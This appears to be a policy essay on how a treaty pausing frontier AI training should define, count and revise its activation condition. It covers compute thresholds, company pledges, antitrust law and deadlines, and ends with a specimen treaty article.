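Double counting would do more harm in a weighted threshold. Suppose a coalition has 86 percent of the world's compute, including 5 percent in the EU. If the certifying body counted that 5 percent once for the member states and again for the EU, the total would come to 91 percent and wrongly meet a 90 percent trigger, starting the pause. The simplest safeguard is to count each chip once, by serial number. The Food Aid Convention similarly listed the European Community and its member states as a single entry with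 one commitment.

The standard clause leaves open what happens if a bloc such as the EU ratifies before its members. Counting all the chips in Europe once the EU alone has ratified would be risky, because national governments might keep control of military data centres. A chip should count only when every authority whose order might be needed to shut it down has accepted the pause. If one European parliament delayed ratification, the count would rise more slowly, but only that country's chips would be missing.

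### Which trigger is hardest to manipulate?

The hardest trigger condition to fake is ratification by both the United States and China, because moving chips or recruiting allies cannot substitute for either country's ratification. Either country can still block the pause by not ratifying, but other governments can see which one has held out. The treaty would also need to ban reservations, because otherwise either country could ratify it and exempt the training runs that matter most.

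A compute threshold is easier to manipulate in both directions. Counting only chips whose host and owner have both joined, and taking the world total from chip makers, makes it difficult to trigger the pause early. But the stricter the limit on outside compute, the fewer chips it takes to block the pause. In the earlier certification example, the secretariat's first total was 100,000 H100-equivalents below the limit, so moving slightly more than that to a non-party would block the pause. A single commercial deal can be about that size. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle had agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years before cancelling in November 2026.

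Some risk of obstruction is still better than letting a government start the pause while keeping its own chips outside it. A blocked pause can start after the next count, but states that stopped too early may not be able to catch up. The transfer ban makes obstruction harder, but it binds only states that have ratified. Before ratification, governments would have to rely on their own export laws, which can be incomplete. The American rule of November 2026, for example, doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

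## Should AI companies' own pledges count?

When a government ratifies a pause, it is mostly promising that the companies on its territory will stop training large models. Several leaders of these companies have said they would slow down if their rivals did. If such statements counted towards the activation condition, a pause might start sooner, perhaps before every important government had ratified it.

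### What have the companies promised?

So far, AI companies' pledges have mostly been statements of support for slower progress. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The law firm Holland & Knight summarises its three steps as independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with non-democratic governments too. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei was asking for slower progress rather than a halt, so none of them agreed to stop training by backing him.

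The companies have commercial reasons not to slow down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay appeared.

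Two companies have also paused some of their work on their own. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

In November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also held back general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But the delay has no participation condition. Anthropic will extend it if its security and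 alignment work is unfinished in January, whatever its competitors are doing.

Anthropic came closest to promising a conditional pause in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. This is a fair outline of an activation condition, but Anthropic didn't specify which developers' participation would be enough. "We expect" is also a prediction about Anthropic's own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise.

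In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His first remark is compatible with the June statement if he meant a pause without China, which is how the blogger thezvi reads part of it. But thezvi presumes that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if every relevant party joined, and wants him to say so plainly. Until he does, nobody can tell what participation in a pause would satisfy Anthropic.

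Hassabis has been more direct, though only in an interview. In January 2026 a journalist asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause. He answered "I think so", according to the transcript in Shapira (*Special Report*). A policy lead at Google DeepMind later posted a meme mocking the idea of a coordinated slowdown, which left Shapira unsure whether Hassabis had been speaking for the company.

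In March 2026, protesters in San Francisco planned to ask AI companies for a firmer commitment to stop research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop. They left Google DeepMind off their route because of Hassabis's informal agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026). Such a commitment would barely constrain a company, since a single start-up could keep the condition from ever being met by refusing to agree. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which is consistent with what Hassabis said.

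OpenAI's charter, which Shapira cites, promises that if a safety-minded project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. But Rodriguez notes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for its own development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Astral Codex Ten observes that the new policy also does not explicitly commit Anthropic to a mutual pause.

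None of these statements is a binding commitment to pause. The companies' firmest recent promise was to admit independent evaluators. Anthropic offered them access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi, the companies are admitting evaluators but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property. If a company struggles to keep a promise about access for a few months, other governments should be wary of stopping their own training because that company has promised to pause.

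### Can employees supply the trigger?

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. None of the first twenty people listed works for a Chinese developer. The signatories want the ability to slow down but do not promise to use it, so their signatures cannot count towards a trigger.

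A May 2026 proposal would ask researchers to pledge to stop advancing AI models for at least a set number of months once enough colleagues at the leading companies had made the same pledge. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company, identifying the company only by a letter. The initial list of companies included Alibaba, DeepSeek and five American developers.

The proposal is an assurance contract among individual researchers, so none of them risks a job by stopping alone. The tally of pledges would also show management how many might leave. However, someone would have to confirm that each pledger worked at the company without revealing the pledger's identity to the employer, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to do this. Foreign researchers on some American visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs, and researchers in China might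 face worse than dismissal.

The number of researchers is also a poor measure of a company's capacity, because a few of them may be much more important than the rest, and software can increasingly do the work of the others. Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. A walkout might still slow a company whose government had refused to ratify, but a treaty should not count that company's chips as idle just because its staff have walked out.

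### Alexander, Irving and the order of events

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA", which argues against the idea that safety-minded companies and countries should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined SURA as the view that they must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and that their safety-minded employees should quit. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, quotes this definition and summarises the argument.

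Alexander distinguishes Plan A, working for a global pause, from Plan C, which covers everything else. Under Plan C the race continues, and the most careful companies try to stay far enough ahead to make their systems safe before anyone else catches up. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he places much of the hope for a good outcome in Plan C. But if the careful companies have already stopped, the careless ones will be in front. One critic, thezvi, considers the likely failure of Plan A to be Alexander's strongest point, but doubts that modest steps towards a unilateral stop would harm Plan C much.

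Alexander does not object to conditional pauses. In a reply to critics quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. He had earlier written *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten), a satirical dialogue in which an opponent of a mutual pause keeps attacking a unilateral one.

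In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of making a similar mistake by attacking only the crudest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves its staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training. The company can define the pause to suit its existing teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition, and later adapt it to what other companies and countries are doing.

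Under Irving's plan, a company stops training first and then checks whether any others have followed, whereas under an activation condition it would keep training until enough others had committed to pausing.

A short trial could be worthwhile even if it would probably fail. Suppose a company would lose 6 units of value from a six-week pause if nobody followed, and gain 60 from a shared pause. It would break even if the chance that others follow were about 9 percent. But if losing six weeks let a reckless rival take the lead, the loss might be 60 instead of 6, and the company would then need a 50 percent chance. Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Irving is about the size of this loss, which grows with the length of the trial.

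Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, distrusts the estimates that companies would make here. He argues that Plan C means racing in practice, because its reasoning is that the good people must build dangerous AI before the bad people do. Any company can apply that reasoning to itself, and one that does will consider losing six weeks very harmful.

Irving also disputes that a conditional pause is strictly easier to obtain than a unilateral one. The argument that it is easier is that a company willing to stop whatever its rivals did should also be willing to stop if they stopped. Irving answers that a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies' behaviour, interpreted using game theory, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

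Anthropic's November delay shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has paused. Anthropic has postponed pretraining one model and held back releases, but it has not announced a halt to research. A new internal rule keeps a newly trained frontier model from working on future models, but only for 14 days, and safety work is exempt. If OpenAI had promised to match an Anthropic pause, its managers could honestly argue that the condition had been met or that it had not, and a great deal of revenue would depend on which argument won.

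Irving's objection seems right for promises that companies make to one another today, but it is weaker against a treaty with a certifying body. Once that body has issued a dated certificate and national law requires compliance, OpenAI would not have to work out what Anthropic was doing. Alexander's objection is also weaker against a treaty that covers the careless companies, but it remains a good reason not to start a long pause without them.

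### Would a joint pause be legal?

Companies that agreed to pause together might break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat price-fixing and naked agreements to limit output as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them as necessary. Felstead warns that a joint pause could fall into this category because rival companies would be promising one another not to build or release new models.

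The companies might lose even if a court applied the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress based the Sherman Act on the view that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, which fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

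The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, they have no agreement and the legal risk is low. A contract between the developers is much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output.

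The terms that would make rivals trust the pause, such as verification and penalties for leaving, are also evidence that an agreement exists. Tabarrok's assurance contracts rely on a court to enforce them, but a court might punish AI companies for carrying out theirs.

Irving's plan has an advantage under antitrust law, because a company that stops alone has made no agreement with its competitors. Its legal position would be less certain if it announced that it would resume on 1 March unless two named rivals had stopped, since a plaintiff could call that an invitation to collude.

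Lawyers and companies have suggested several remedies:

- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. They have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Guidance would reassure companies somewhat, but federal enforcement policy does not bind state attorneys general.
- The government could mediate between the companies or waive antitrust restrictions, as Amodei suggested in a footnote to his September essay.
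- Companies could rely on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which eases antitrust rules for some joint ventures. Holland & Knight warns that it gives only partial protection. Companies that jointly fund safety research while setting their own development timetables would be in a better position than companies that agree to slow down.
- Congress could require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

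A law that required a pause when a treaty's activation condition was met would work in the same way as the last of these, and would also cover companies that had made no pledge. Amodei made this argument for regulation in September, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which objects that his proposals would protect established companies from new ones. That worry is reasonable for expensive licensing rules, but it applies less well to a voluntary pause among the leading companies, which would give their competitors time to catch up. A compulsory pause for everyone would keep the leaders ahead while it lasted, so competition authorities should keep monitoring what they charge for their existing models. Felstead, too, wants any exemption to be narrow.

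### Five ways to count a pledge

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and the pause starts when participants hold 80. Ratifying states hold 72 units, counting only chips whose host and owner are both inside the treaty. A company in Arden owns 20 of those 72. A second company, in a state that has not ratified, has 16 units, and outsiders who have promised nothing have the remaining 12. Both companies pledge to pause.

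| How the treaty treats the pledges | Share counted | Does the pause start? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds both companies' chips to the states' total | 108% | Yes |
| Counts each chip once and accepts pledges in full | 88% | Yes |
| Counts each chip once, with pledged chips outside the treaty at half weight | 80% | Yes |
| Counts only chips that national law can stop | 72% | No |
| Keeps the 80% test for states and adds a separate condition for companies | 72% | No |

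The first result is absurd because it counts the Arden company's chips twice. A register of serial numbers would prevent double counting, but the second company's pledge would still be a weak substitute for a state's ratification. Its board could revoke the pledge, a new owner could ignore it, or its government could seize the chips. If the company resumed training, outsiders would have 28 units instead of 12 while Arden and the other members had stopped training.

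Giving a company's pledge half weight treats the outsiders as having 20 units, but they will have 12 if the company keeps its word and 28 if it doesn't. Early signers need to know whether they would be safe if the outsiders had 28, which a calculation using 20 can't show.

Discounting pledges would make more sense if many small companies made independent decisions, because the average would then be a good guide to the total. But there are only a few leading AI companies, and they watch each other closely. If five of them each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a pledge, there would be a 59 percent chance that all five kept it. Clauses like OpenAI's also allow one company to relax its safeguards because another has, so a single breach could lead the rest to relax theirs.

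A pledge from a developer that rents its chips should not count toward the participants' total, because the chips' owner could rent them to someone else. An owner's pledge should count only if the host state can enforce it.

Counting only what national law can stop is the safest of these rules. It seems right that company pledges then add nothing to the total, because the chips of a company under such a law already count through its state. The rule also means that a ratification should not count until the state has a law that lets it shut down its companies' training runs. Otherwise Arden might stop its companies while another member was still asking its own to cooperate.

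The law would have to require a pause, not just slower development. Amodei's legislative proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams. That would slow the companies down, but they could keep training, so their chips should not count as paused.

### A separate condition for companies

Negotiators could count only states' pledges toward the compute threshold and also require particular companies to accept the pause. This second requirement might cover every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would focus attention on the organisations that know how to train frontier models, which counting chips cannot do.

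If the pause required every company's consent, a single company could block what governments had agreed to. A company that expected the pause to ruin it could refuse to sign, and training would continue in every country. The treaty should instead require evidence that each listed company's government has the legal power to make it stop, and that inspectors have access to its sites and records. A cooperative company could speed this up by letting inspectors in before the law required it. A company that refused would delay the pause only until its government forced it to comply.

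The list would also need updating, because researchers can leave to found new companies. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, both co-founders of OpenAI, signed the employees' statement as chief scientist of Thinking Machines and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, respectively. A list drawn up in 2022 would have included neither company.

A voluntary agreement among companies could be useful before any treaty exists, if the law allowed it. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Using his lower figure, if all of them stopped and no Chinese developer did, they could pause for perhaps six months before a Chinese rival caught up. If even one leading American developer stayed out, the others might be able to pause for only a few weeks or months. The agreement would therefore have to take effect only once every leading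 American developer had joined, and to last a year it would need the Chinese developers as well.

The companies would also need someone to announce a common starting date and confirm that training had stopped. Evaluators embedded in the companies could do this. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an embedded evaluator. A firm with a contract of that size should not be the only judge of whether its client has stopped training.

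OpenAI has suggested another source of evidence, the perplexity of its base models, which measures how poorly a model predicts text (thezvi, in *AI #197*). Companies could use it to compare how fast they are progressing. It would be weak evidence of a pause, though, because a company secretly training a better model would not publish the new figure.

National law would be more reliable than any of this, and its prospects have improved since Felstead wrote in June that nothing suggested such a law was imminent. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that after the November elections Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67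 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

Wiblin sees signs that Congress might pass smaller measures by majorities of that size, such as whistleblower protection at AI companies and mandatory incident reporting. These would help the government tell whether companies were keeping their promises, but would not give it the power to make them stop.

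## Should the condition expire or change over time?

Governments that promise to pause may have to wait years for the others, and AI will keep improving while they wait. A treaty therefore has to settle three separate matters of timing:

- how long a ratification counts while the activation condition remains unmet
- whether the required level of participation changes during the wait
- how often the certifying body updates each country's weight.

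Drafters can decide separately how long the pledge lasts and whether its threshold and weights change over time. For example, a pledge could last five years, with a threshold fixed at 95 percent and weights that change every quarter.

### How long should an unmet pledge stay open?

The nuclear test ban and the Hong Kong Convention set no deadline for enough states to join. The Hong Kong Convention took effect after sixteen years, but the test ban has still not taken effect after thirty. An open-ended offer can outlast any one hostile government, but it doesn't force any government to decide.

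Amendments to the United States Constitution show what can happen with and without a deadline. Each needs ratification by three-quarters of the states, and Congress only sometimes sets a time limit. An amendment on congressional pay, sent to the states in 1789 without a deadline, took effect in 1992. The Equal Rights Amendment of 1972 needed 38 states to ratify it within seven years. Only 35 had done so by 1979, and Congress extended the deadline to June 1982, but no more states ratified in time. Three more ratified between 2017 and 2020, which started a dispute over whether they were too late. Several states had also voted to withdraw their ratifications. A pause treaty should say in advance what happens to late ratifications and whether a country can withdraw an early one.

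The 2001 cocoa agreement had a softer deadline, since missing it led to a meeting at which willing governments could start the agreement without the rest. This rule is sensible for cocoa, but it would be dangerous for a pause because the activation condition is supposed to prevent a partial start.

A deadline works best when missing it hurts the states that are holding out. In 1997 the American government hurried to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention because the treaty was about to take effect without it. If a pause treaty instead expires at its deadline, the holdouts lose nothing they wanted and the states that ratified have to start over, so an opponent can defeat the treaty by waiting.

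Suppose one indispensable state has a 20 percent chance of ratifying in any year. An offer that stays open for ten years has an 89 percent chance of success, and one that closes after five has a 67 percent chance. The shorter deadline would have to raise the yearly chance to 36 percent to match the ten-year offer.

Deadlines seem to focus attention, though often very late. The United States and Russia renewed New START, their treaty limiting nuclear weapons, only days before its ten-year term ran out in February 2021. They extended it for five years, but Finke recounts that Russia suspended its participation during that time, and the treaty has now expired. But New START was already in force, so both governments had limits and inspections to lose. They would lose nothing comparable if a pledge expired before its condition was met.

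Finke also warns that the end of a fixed term gives lobbyists a date to organise around, and that AI developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare for faster development. The lobbying problem also applies to pledges whose condition has not yet been met. If every parliament had to vote again in 2031, AI companies would know when and where to lobby.

Automatic renewal reduces this problem because a pledge continues unless a government gives notice. A government can still leave, but it has to do so publicly. The option to leave should also make ratification easier. Finke argues that states will want a plausible way out of an AI agreement because their views of the risks and benefits are likely to change faster than in other areas of policy.

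A reasonable compromise is a four-year first term, two automatic two-year renewals, and then a final expiry. The Chemical Weapons Convention collected its 65 ratifications in less than four years, so the first term is not unrealistically short. The end of that term would also give a fund like Tabarrok's a date on which to pay early signers their bonus. The final expiry would come after eight years, when governments would probably need a new text anyway.

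### A threshold that rises or falls on schedule

Suppose the treaty requires signatories to hold 95 percent of the world's AI compute before the pause takes effect, and raises that to 98 percent after three years. The rise makes sense because better algorithms let outsiders do more with the same chips. It also gives governments that want a pause a reason to hurry.

If the share of the world's compute needed to activate the pause rises over time, governments that don't want a pause have a reason to delay. A state with 3 percent of the world's compute cannot block the pause alone with a 95 percent threshold, but it can with a 98 percent threshold. By waiting, it gains a veto that it can use to stop the pause or to demand concessions in return for its consent.

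Lowering the threshold over time to break a deadlock can reward the states that caused it. In the example of ten equal states with exposure to outsiders, each state gets 7 if all ten pause. If the threshold later falls to nine, one state can stay out and get 9, while the nine members get 5.5 each. Every state would therefore like to be the one that waits, but if two of them wait, there are only eight members and the pause doesn't start.

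Waiting also has a drawback, because there is no pause in the meantime. Suppose these payoffs are yearly and the pause has to end on a fixed date five years from now. Joining at once gives a state 7 × 5 = 35. If the threshold falls after one year, staying out until then gives 9 × 4 = 36, which is slightly better. If it falls after two years, staying out gives only 9 × 3 = 27. A later fall therefore tempts fewer states to wait, but it also does less to break the deadlock.

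Early signers risk the most when the missing state is large. In the earlier example, where the leader accounts for half the danger, the leader does best if the other nine states pause without it, but those nine end up worse off than with no treaty. They may have ratified only because the original threshold required the leader, and a lowered threshold would bind them to a pause they never wanted. A falling threshold is more reasonable for disclosure, where an early member risks little.

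### A threshold tied to the danger

Instead of following a schedule, the limit on outside compute could depend on how much computation a dangerous model needs:

outside chips allowed = FLOP needed for a dangerous model ÷ (warning time × useful operations per chip per second)

With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and six months' warning, this gives the limit on outsiders calculated earlier, about 79,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4 percent of a world stock of 20 million. Suppose that a year later, better algorithms have cut the computation needed by two-thirds and the stock has grown to 52 million. Outsiders could then have only about 26,000, so members would need 99.95 percent of the stock, up from 99.6 percent.

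This formula follows the danger more closely than a schedule could, but it also makes the pause harder to start as AI becomes more dangerous. Delay helps small holders of chips most. For example, a state with 50,000 chips could not block the pause alone in the first year but could in the second. A government that wanted to keep training could also understate how much compute a dangerous model needs, and so make the condition impossible to meet. The treaty should therefore limit how far the formula can tighten the threshold. Beyond that limit, the parties would have to rely on denying chips to outsiders.

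Nobody knows the first number in the formula. OpenAI's recent proposals would instead tie limits to a model's measured capability. On 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says these limits could evolve as confidence in safeguards increases and human capabilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. These thresholds are danger triggers, but the same measurements could be used in a participation threshold.

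OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure, alongside other evaluations. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that further transformative capabilities should appear when log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting each token (a piece of text), reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what those capabilities would be. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim objects that developers divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token.

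For example, suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 91. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their errors per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second seems to have gone far past Pachocki's range. Measuring the error per character would fix this, but not the other problems that Pachocki lists, as reported in Mint's *Explained*. Developers test their models on different data, and nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, also greatly increases capabilities without reducing perplexity.

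These weaknesses make perplexity unsuitable for an automatic formula, although it could be useful evidence at a review. A fixed schedule is also unreliable because it depends on forecasts. According to Mint, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. If he is right, a schedule written in 2026 might be wrong before any state had ratified it. The safest course is to review the threshold every year and leave it unchanged by default.

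### Updating the weights

A coalition's share of the world's AI compute can shrink even if the threshold stays the same and no state leaves. If outsiders start with 5 of the world's 100 units and triple their holdings every year while members double theirs, the coalition's share falls every year.

| | Outsiders' units | Members' units | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 95 | 95% |
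| After 1 year | 15 | 190 | 92.7% |
| After 2 years | 45 | 380 | 89.4% |
| After 3 years | 135 | 760 | 84.9% |

After two years the outsiders hold about 10.6 percent. A condition of at least 95 percent is true on the first day but becomes false almost immediately. A margin would delay this. At the same growth rates, the condition would stay true for about seven months if outsiders began with 4 percent, 16 months if they began with 3 percent, and 28 months if they began with 2 percent.

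This matters before the pause begins if the treaty has other conditions. A coalition might reach 96 percent while still two ratifications short of the minimum number of states. If those take a year, its share will have fallen below 95 percent. The certifying body should therefore check every condition in the same count, using the chips each state has at that time.

The outsiders' share also understates how much their compute has grown. If 100 units are 20 million H100-equivalents, the outsiders have gone from 1 million to 9 million in two years. At the speed assumed earlier, that would cut the time they need for a Grok 4-sized training run from about two weeks to 39 hours. If the members' compute had grown at the same rate, the outsiders' share would still be 5 percent, even though they had 9 million chips. Each count should therefore report the number of outside chips as well as the percentage.

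### Should a pause end when its condition stops being true?

If the duty to pause lapsed automatically when members' share fell below the threshold, an outsider could end the pause by buying chips. If members held 97 percent and the condition required 95 percent, the outsider would need about 2.1 more units, which would cost roughly $6.7 billion at the prices used earlier. A member that regretted joining could quietly help the outsider. The pause would also end just when outsiders were catching up, and every member would return to the race at once.

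Under the opposite rule, outsiders' growth would change nothing, so Arden would stay bound while they overtook it. Arden could try to withdraw by claiming that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, as many arms treaties allow. But Finke rates such clauses low on verifiability and notes that governments have disagreed about whether some withdrawals were legitimate. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

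A count is more definite for governments. If it shows too much compute outside the pause, the pause could continue while each party gained the right to give four months' notice of withdrawal, the period Finke recommends. If another count during those four months showed that outsiders were back under the limit, the notice would be void. The parties could use the four months to stop chip sales or persuade the outsider to join. Anyone who fears a dangerous model more than being overtaken might prefer a longer notice period, because each withdrawal adds another developer to the race.

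A member's departure differs from growth outside the agreement because each member's incentive to stay depends on knowing that its exit could release the others. If the United States or China left, the remaining parties should therefore be free to stop pausing that same day.

### Who can change the rules?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body change the FLOP limits on training, though either the United States or China can veto a change. If inaction would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The body can also test models trained within the limits to find out whether the limits need revising.

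Larger changes require an amendment, which takes effect once the Executive Council agrees unanimously. The council must also hold a review conference every three years. If the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow almost eighteen-fold between one conference and the next. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter.

These procedures govern the limits in an agreement that is already in force. They could not be used to revise an activation condition, because the technical body and the council would not exist until after the condition had been met. A preparatory commission could revise it instead, provided the treaty gave the commission this power from the day negotiators adopted the text. The thirty-day rule would be worth copying. If somebody discovered a much more efficient training method a week before the pause, the head of the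 commission could then postpone the start while governments considered the evidence.

Changing an activation condition also raises a problem of consent. If Arden promised to pause once no more than 2 percent of compute remained outside the treaty, other states should not be able to vote to raise that limit to 10 percent. Tightening the limit threatens Arden less, because it would pause later and more safely, but opponents of the pause could keep tightening the limit so that the pause never starts. The treaty should make tightening easier than loosening, but restrict both.

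Finke proposes four criteria for judging when to relax limits on AI, and they partly apply to activation. A condition should be accurate even when companies or governments try to game it, verifiable, respectful of national sovereignty, and supported by precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first and verifiability third, which makes sense when the parties have to judge whether AI has become safe. An activation condition depends on who has joined and where the chips are. Inspectors can check both, so drafters can demand more verifiability.

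Finke would have a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxation during the first five years. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Deferring the activation condition in this way would work badly, because Arden's parliament would be ratifying a promise without knowing what would bring it into effect. The treaty can leave the details of counting to a later body, but it should fix the threshold and the limits on changing it.

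### A specimen clause

The following clause assumes that the treaty opens for signature on 1 March 2027, with the activation condition (including a limit on outside compute) in Article 19 and the counting method in an annex.

**Article 20: Duration and revision of the activation condition**

1. A state's ratification of the duty to pause counts towards Article 19 until 1 March 2031. It then renews for two years, and once more for another two, unless the state notifies the depositary during the last 90 days of a term. A state may not withdraw its ratification at any other time before the pause begins. If the pause has not begun by 1 March 2035, all ratifications of the duty lapse, and later ones have no effect.

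2. The secretariat counts AI chips every quarter by the method in the annex. Each count replaces the previous one. A ratification carries the weight of the chips that qualify on the date of the count, whatever the state held when it ratified. All the conditions in Article 19 must hold in the same count.

3. The states that have ratified shall review the limit on outside compute on 1 March 2029 and every year after that until the pause begins. They may reduce it by a two-thirds majority that includes the United States and China, if those states have ratified, but never to less than half of its original level. An increase applies only to states that accept it in writing, and the secretariat shall count the chips of all other states as outside the pause. No change applies to a count that has already opened.

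4. If new evidence shows that outsiders could train a dangerous model much sooner than the last review assumed, the head of the secretariat may postpone the start of the pause once, for up to thirty days.

5. Once the pause has begun, growth in outside compute does not end it. If a count shows that outside compute exceeds the limit, the parties shall meet within 30 days, and any party may give four months' notice of withdrawal. The notice is void if a later count within those four months shows that outside compute has returned to the limit or below it. If the United States or China withdraws, every other party may end its pause on the same day.
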